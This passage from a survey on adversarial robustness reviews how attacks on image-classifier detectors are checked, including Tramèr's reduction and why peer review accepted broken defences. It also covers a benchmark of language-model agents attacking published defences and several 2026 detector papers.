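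| Attack on the wrong system | The image fools the model under attack but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

For the fourth alarm, let L(i) be the best loss found up to step i, where lower is better for the attacker. After n steps, the alarm goes off if

( L(n − 10) − L(n) ) / ( L(0) − L(n) ) ≥ 1%

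If the loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole attack, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last 10 steps, those 10 steps account for 0.2/4 = 5% of the total decrease, so the attack needs more steps.

The third alarm exposed a fault in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). Their versions of PGD returned the last image even if it failed and an earlier one had succeeded. This matters particularly for attacks on detectors, because these attacks often alternate between fooling the classifier and evading the detector.

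Researchers check the first two alarms on a few images before running the full attack, because the remaining steps are pointless if the gradient is useless. They then run the attack, check the next three alarms and apply any remedies. If the attack still fails, they test it with an unlimited budget.

Pintor and colleagues tried this on defences with known faults, using 100 test images for each. One was the detector by Yu and colleagues, whose version of PGD left out the sign of the gradient. With 50 steps, that attack left one part of the detector with 77% robust accuracy. The attack had not converged, and it failed on most of a small sample even with an unlimited budget. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign and doubled the steps, accuracy fell to 1%. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken the same detector, but with a completely different search, which left the effect of the missing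 sign unclear. The newer result suggests the effect was large, at least for that part of the detector, although the extra steps may have contributed.

Sotgiu and colleagues' evaluation of deep neural rejection had the same omission. This detector adds a class for attacks to the classifier, and PGD sometimes got stuck in that class, much as FGSM images had ended up in the "adversarial" class of Grosse's network. A version of PGD that took more steps and avoided the added class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

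Strong off-the-shelf attacks gave inconsistent results on both detectors. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 3% on the detector by Yu and colleagues and to 2% on deep neural rejection. With another standard loss, it reduced robust accuracy only to 68% and 20%, respectively. The stuck-search alarm went off on both detectors with this second loss, so it would have warned a designer who had tried only that loss.

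Two sound evaluations triggered no alarms, one of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. Pintor and colleagues next examined six well-regarded robust classifiers. All six triggered the stuck-search alarm, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that those evaluations were unreliable. This shows that the attacks can get stuck, but not that the reported accuracies are badly wrong, because an attack may search effectively among perturbations up to 8/255 and still get stuck among much larger ones.

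The alarm for attacking the wrong system goes off whenever an image fools the classifier but the detector rejects it. A good detector should reject such images, so the alarm can reveal that an attack was oblivious but not that the detector is weak. The absence of alarms does not prove robustness either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

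### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector's claimed robustness can also be checked without running code. Tramèr proved that any detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input. A claim about a detector's robustness therefore implies a claim about a classifier's, which is easier to judge because researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be.

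As before, let F be the complete system, which returns either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥. The new classifier, C, handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. If F accepts x̂, return the label that F gives it.
2. If F rejects x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose F is robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y. By definition, F labels x as y, and for every point within ε of x, it either outputs y or rejects the point. Now suppose an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. There are two cases.

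If F accepts x̂, it must give the label y, because x̂ is within ε of x. C returns the same label and is correct.

If F rejects x̂, C starts its search. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and F accepts it. C may find some other accepted point x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x. F accepts x′ and must therefore label it y. C is correct again, whichever accepted point it finds.

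C is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where F is robust at ε, so C's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as F's robust accuracy with detection at ε. C is also at least as accurate as F on clean images, since it copies F's label whenever F accepts.

An invented example with one input value shows why the distance halves. A picture of a truck has the value 0, and ε is 4. F labels everything from −1 to 1 "truck", rejects everything else between −5 and 5, and labels 5 and above "ship". It is robust at distance 4, because an attacker who moves the picture by up to 4 gets either "truck" or a rejection. If the attacker moves it to 2, C searches from 0 to 4, where F accepts only points it labels "truck". If the attacker moves it to 3, C searches from 1 to 5 and may find the ship at 5. F's guarantee does not rule that out, because 3 is more than ε/2 from the original, so C's search extends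 beyond ε.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The reverse also holds for the L2 and L∞ distances. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a system that rejects every input with a differently labelled point within ε/2 is robust with detection at ε. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports results consistent with this link between the two tasks. Making the underlying classifier more robust, by adversarial training or by training on noisy images, also improved the detector's balance between true and false positives.

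### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem can be applied to a 2019 CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues. Its reported results amount to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that is right, the classifier C has a robust accuracy of at least 75% at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that budget, so the results would imply more than double the best known robust accuracy, an advance Miller and colleagues did not mention.

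Tramèr made this comparison for fourteen detectors. For twelve of them, the claim implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. The table shows ten of the fourteen, including a 2019 detector by Jha and colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma (LID) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
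| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li (generative classifier) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth (noise test) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
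| Jha | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is a fair description of most of them, but the classifier implied by Yu's detector beats the state of the art by only 2 points, and the one implied by Feinman's by 7. Most of the claimed figures are lower limits, so the real claims may be stronger.

Many designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of how the detectors would perform against the strongest possible attack. The comparison is fair to designers who concluded that their detector resists attackers in general, but not to those who said only that it catches images from certain programs, because they never claimed a robust accuracy.

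The detectors by Roth and Jha pass the check, but a claim that passes can still be false. Roth's noise test caught none of the images from the best logit-matching attack, so its true robust accuracy was far below the claimed 66%.

Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the larger claims plausible. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table in *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, the top robust accuracy is 71.07% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, from a 2023 model trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The same model is still first in 2026 on CodeSOTA's benchmark page *Adversarial Robustness*, five points ahead of a model from 2021. That page lists only three models, so the current record may be somewhat higher.

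These figures are for a budget of 8/255, so they are comparable to a detector's claim at 16/255. Lee's claim implies 81% at 10/255, and Li's implies 80% at 13/255. Both are well above 71%, even though these budgets are harder to defend against than the leaderboard's 8/255.

### What the slow classifier leaves open

Classifier C is far too slow to build in practice, because Step 2 searches a 3,072-dimensional space for a point that a neural network accepts, and no known method can do this quickly and reliably. C has therefore never competed on a leaderboard, and RobustBench would not normally admit it. According to RobustBench's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, classifiers with an optimisation loop often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

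A detector's designer could still defend an impressive result. The best classifiers we know of are all fast enough to run, but a classifier with unlimited time might be much more robust. If so, the detector's result would imply nothing surprising.

Tramèr gives reasons to doubt that unlimited computing time would make classifiers more robust, though he says nobody knows. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data more than of computing power. For one artificial task, other researchers have proved that robust classification needs more data, however much computation is available. The classifier C uses no more training data than the detector, and spends its additional time only when it labels an image.

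Marro and Lombardi give the best argument that a defender can have the advantage. They proved that making a network robust during training is, in the worst case, a harder kind of problem than attacking it, assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity. A defence that runs when the model is used can reverse this. Their example, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if a change of at most ε would alter its label. It therefore flags any adversarial image within ε of a correctly labelled original, because the original is a nearby point with a different label. An attacker allowed changes larger than ε then faces a harder problem, in the worst case, than the defender.

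So slow computation can provide real protection. But Counter-Attack also flags every clean image within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently, which would be nearly every clean image with an ordinary classifier. It needs a classifier that is already robust, so it doesn't show that long computation can give a fragile system high robust accuracy.

Results for robust classification and detection match closely where both have mathematical proofs. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector has 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures are 33% and 32%. Tramèr points out that this is weaker support than it seems, because unlimited time would certainly help with proofs, since a computer could check every point in the ball.

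The theorem also depends on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches, whose size is usually the number of adjacent pixels the attacker may change. Patch detectors such as SpaNN need other checks.

Refuting a particular claim still requires adversarial images that the detector accepts. Tramèr and colleagues produced them for the detectors by Roth, Li and Yu, and Athalye and colleagues produced them for Ma's detector. Tramèr did not attack Miller's or Raghuram's detectors. He wrote that stronger attacks could probably break Raghuram's, and that if they could not, its designers deserved credit for a huge advance in robust classification.

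## Why peer review passed these papers

Some of the checks in the previous section need only the numbers printed in a paper, so reviewers could have made them before publication. We know much less about why reviewers accepted these papers than about what was wrong with them. Most of the explanations come from the researchers who later broke the defences.

### Mistakes that were visible in print

The clearest cases come from IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. Sabre appeared there in 2024 with its impossible accuracy on MNIST. Carlini's post about Sabre also describes a defence the conference had accepted a year earlier. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 2.5, although pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already allows any change. They also reported that an attacker who could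 overwrite the central 90% of the pixels could not fool the classifier, although on MNIST that area contains almost the whole digit.

Reviewers could have rejected these claims without running code or designing an attack, but most of the failed evaluations were harder to recognise. A missing sign in an attack program may appear only in the code, and reviewers cannot tell a badly chosen weight λ from a well-chosen one by reading the paper.

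### What the re-evaluators suspect

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) discussed the thirteen defences he had just helped to break. He thought that good evaluations were hard, especially for people trained in machine learning and not in security, and that there were too few qualified reviewers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defences, so a few were likely to reach reviewers who had never attacked one. If each of 75 submissions has a 5% chance of getting no experienced reviewer, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets none.

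Carlini's other explanation was incentives. Someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to spend more time breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. He did not think anyone set out to do a bad evaluation.

A field can publish mostly broken defences even if its researchers are honest and both they and the reviewers catch many mistakes. As an invented example, suppose researchers try 100 ideas for detectors, and 5 of them work. They attack their own detectors, find 80% of the 95 failures, and drop those ideas. The other 19 failures look robust, so 19 of the 24 papers they submit are wrong. If reviewers reject half of the wrong papers and accept all the others, about two thirds of the accepted papers are still wrong.

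Carlini also blamed reviewers for expecting too much. In his view, a paper had to claim high accuracy against every kind of attacker to be accepted, while good papers with narrower claims kept getting rejected. Reviewers with this preference would favour the claims least likely to be true.

Four years later, Carlini was less sure of the cause. He wrote that he had no idea why conferences still accepted such papers, and guessed that people did not realise how hard the problem was. He argued that a reviewer who receives a supposed proof that P = NP knows to call an expert even without understanding the subject. He concluded that the reviewers of the two S&P papers had been either unable to do the work or too busy to do it properly. He inferred this from the accepted papers and gave no evidence from the reviews.

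### Why a break is easier to check than a defence

An attacker can refute a claim of robustness with one method that works, and anyone can check the resulting images. The designer has to show that every possible attack would fail, but a reviewer sees only a list of attacks that failed.

Reviewers rarely run a paper's code, and for a long time many could not have. Seven of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner studied in 2017 had no released code. By 2020, code was available for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

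Released code does not always run. *AutoAdvExBench*, looking for working defences, found 211 suitable papers with code but could reproduce only 46. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Reviewers who receive new code should have less trouble with outdated libraries, but missing instructions would hinder them just as much. Carlini broke the basic trapdoor defence in two and a half hours, but few reviewers have his experience, and all of them have other papers to read.

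Few researchers look for the mistakes after publication either. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. A faulty evaluation can therefore go unchallenged for years until one of these papers includes the defence. In 2024, Carlini estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people had the skills to break such defences, and offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one published at a top security conference before he did.

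### More adaptive tests, but the same result

Adaptive testing became more common between 2017 and 2020, the clearest sign that authors and reviewers had learned something. Carlini called the change a big improvement, although he still counted three papers without an adaptive attack among the thirteen defences of 2020, and attacks still broke all thirteen.

It worried him most that the authors knew about gradient masking. Many argued at length that it did not explain their results, and he wrote that in every such case it did. That may not be true of all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues found no obvious obstacle to gradients in the detectors of Yin and colleagues, where the problem was the attack's loss function. Reviewers who read a long discussion of gradient masking could reasonably have believed that the authors had dealt with it.

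The 2019 guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, were an attempt to pass on this experience. They explain how to state a threat model and how to design and check attacks, from general principles to the settings of particular attacks. They also include a checklist for authors and reviewers.

The two S&P papers are the best argument for such a list. Carlini and his co-authors had already explained in two papers why accuracy above chance is impossible at an L∞ budget of 0.5. A reviewer with no experience of attacks could have checked a graph against that statement. The two S&P papers also show the limits of written advice, because the reviewers either did not know about it or did not apply it.

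A checklist works less well for adaptive attacks, because a reviewer can easily see that a paper includes one but not whether it suits the defence. When designers reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence, as many did in 2020, they satisfy the reviewer without testing the new idea. Tramèr and colleagues warned that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence.

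The failures of 2020 are not a fair test of the guidelines. The thirteen defences came from the preceding two years, but the guidelines were only about a year old, so some designers had finished their experiments before the guidelines were available.

### Can language models do the attacking?

In 2025, Carlini, Tramèr and three colleagues tested how much of this work a language model could do. *AutoAdvExBench* gives the model the code of a published defence, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. The model must alter the images within that budget so that the defence misclassifies them. The budget is the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

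The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences, drawn from the 46 papers that the researchers could reproduce. It also has 24 from an online course on evaluating robustness, whose creators had rewritten known defences to be short and easy to study. A model works as an agent that can write and run programs and respond to the results. Its four steps are to get the defence to run, make it differentiable, try the single-step FGSM attack, and then extend this to PGD.

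The first version appeared in March 2025. The one published at ICML that July added a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble that combined several agents:

| Attacker | Exercise-like defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

(For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the March version gives the number of real defences broken as six in one place and nine in another.)

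Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. The main difficulty was the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to follow. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

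When a defence masked its gradients so that they pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix, and giving it the published paper that had broken the defence did not help much. The agents of early 2025 could therefore sometimes carry out a standard attack on unfamiliar code, but they could not yet design an attack to suit the defence. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do, but no scores for later models seem to have appeared.

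Even an imperfect agent could help reviewers. The March experiments cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a conference could have tested a hundred submissions for less than $400. If the agent succeeds, a short program can confirm that the images are within the perturbation budget and that the system accepts a wrong label for them.

A failed attack by an agent is much less informative than a successful one. Suppose 90% of submitted defences are breakable, and an agent breaks 37% of those. A defence that survives still has an 85% chance of being breakable. If the agent broke 95% of the breakable defences, that chance would fall to 31%. Until agents are that good, authors could misuse a failed automatic attack, like a copied adaptive attack, as proof that they had done the required test.

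### Four detector papers from late 2026

Four detector papers from October and November 2026 are worth checking in detail to see which habits have changed. Three are by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, so the four are not a fair sample of the field.

The main results in *Learning to Verify* and *GraphRectify* come from attacks on the classifier and detector together, which few papers attempted in 2017. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, the most prominent results come from attacks on the classifier alone. The mean AUC on CIFAR-10 for PGD, C&W and an attack that bends the image slightly was 99.5%, but it fell to 79.3% when the attacks also took the detector into account. On STL-10, another set of labelled photographs, it fell from 98.6% to 83.8%. The paper reports these drops but does not explain how the attacks combined their two goals, so readers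 cannot tell whether a better attack would lower the figures further.

Unlike *Learning to Verify*, the response-profile paper reports a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate in only one experiment. There, the detector caught 92.85% of PGD images at a 5% false positive rate. The attack was not designed to evade the detector, so the figure does not show how many images would get through if it were.

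None of the three papers by Vashagh and Razavi-Far reports a search for the best weights for fooling the classifier and evading the detector. *GraphRectify* sets both weights to 1 in all of its 2,700 evaluations, which cover many combinations of datasets, networks and training conditions. Trying a range of weights on a few combinations would have tested security better than adding more combinations.

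The results in *GraphRectify* also contain a warning sign, which is that the detector's AUC rose as the attacks took more steps. It was 0.836 under one-step FGSM, 0.874 under 20-step PGD, and 0.912 under a 100-step attack. The attack's loss may be responsible, because it keeps rewarding confidence after the label has changed. The AUC doesn't measure whether an image fooled the classifier, so the longer attacks may still have done better overall. Vashagh and Razavi-Far could settle this by reporting, for each attack, the share of images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

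In *Learning to Verify*, three different L∞ attacks got past the detector on CIFAR-10 at almost the same rate, between 57.1% and 57.5%. This suggests that the attacks had converged, but all three optimized jointly for fooling the classifier and evading the detector, so they could share a weakness. The attacks were also targeted. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine for each image and would probably succeed more often.

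Both papers use the standard L∞ budget of 8/255. The L2 attack that *Learning to Verify* almost never detected on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers had a budget of 3.0, which is large for such small pictures. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, this budget allows each value to change by almost 14 out of 255, so it would have been useful to test a smaller L2 budget too.

On STL-10, the same attack succeeded only 37.6% of the time. STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far used them at that size, the same budget allows a change of less than 5 out of 255 per value, which might explain much of the difference.

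*Learning to Verify* links to its code, while the other two papers by Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no link in their main text. *Learning to Verify* also attacks each competing detector directly. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, four detectors based on confidence or internal activations each caught less than 1% of the images crafted to evade them. Their results against ordinary PGD do not show this weakness.

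The paper also reports a result unfavourable to its own idea, which is to train the detector with "signatures", the typical activation patterns for each class. The signatures improved accuracy on clean images but lowered the AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 83.2% to 79.1%. Without training against evasive attacks, the AUC fell to about 1%, so that training provides nearly all of the protection.

### A proof in place of an attack

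*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, from October 2026, avoids the problem of testing every attack by proving that none can succeed. The proof needs a known limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the classifier's outputs can change as the image changes. Let q(x) be the lead of the predicted class over its strongest rival. If an attacker changes the label by moving the image a distance of at most ε, the difference between the two classes' scores has to swing from at least q(x) in favour of the old label to at least q(x′) in favour of the new one. For L2 distance, this gives

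q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε

Since q(x) cannot be negative, a detector that rejects every image with a lead of √2 · L · ε or less catches every successful attack within the budget. A reviewer can check this argument without judging the strength of any attack.

The detector has a high false positive rate. On a network built to have L = 1, it rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. The paper reports these figures next to the detection rates, so readers can see the tradeoff.

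For ordinary networks, whose L nobody can usefully calculate, the paper estimates it separately for each image. The simpler of its two detectors runs a ten-step attack on the incoming image z and obtains a second image z′ within ε of it. Both leads are then measures of how far z's label is ahead, so q(z′) is negative if the attack has changed the label. The rule and the estimate L′ are

reject if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε, where L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

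Putting the estimate into the rule gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which is true exactly when q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an image whenever its own ten-step attack can change the label. The method is close to Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack, but it uses a quick approximate attack instead of an exact one.

The detector also rejects many clean images when used with an ordinary classifier. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it caught every attack in the main test but rejected 15.3% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.05, 29.5% at 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Carlini and Wagner needed a mean distortion of 0.169 to fool their own undefended CIFAR-10 network, so the budgets with tolerable false positive rates may be too small to cover many real attacks. At a budget of 0.5, adversarial training reduced the false positive rate of the paper's other detector from 93.6% to 32.2%.

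The guarantee is weaker on ordinary networks. The paper describes 62% to 83% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images as formally certified, but the condition for certification depends on the clean original, which a defender does not have. The percentages also come from images made with one attack, so they could be lower for another.

An adaptive attack in the paper maximizes the wrong label's lead. It never got past either detector on CIFAR-10 and succeeded at most 2.8% of the time on ImageNet. The attack is sensible, but it does not directly target the ten-step search that the simpler detector depends on. An attacker could instead look for a misclassified image from which that search fails to reach another label.
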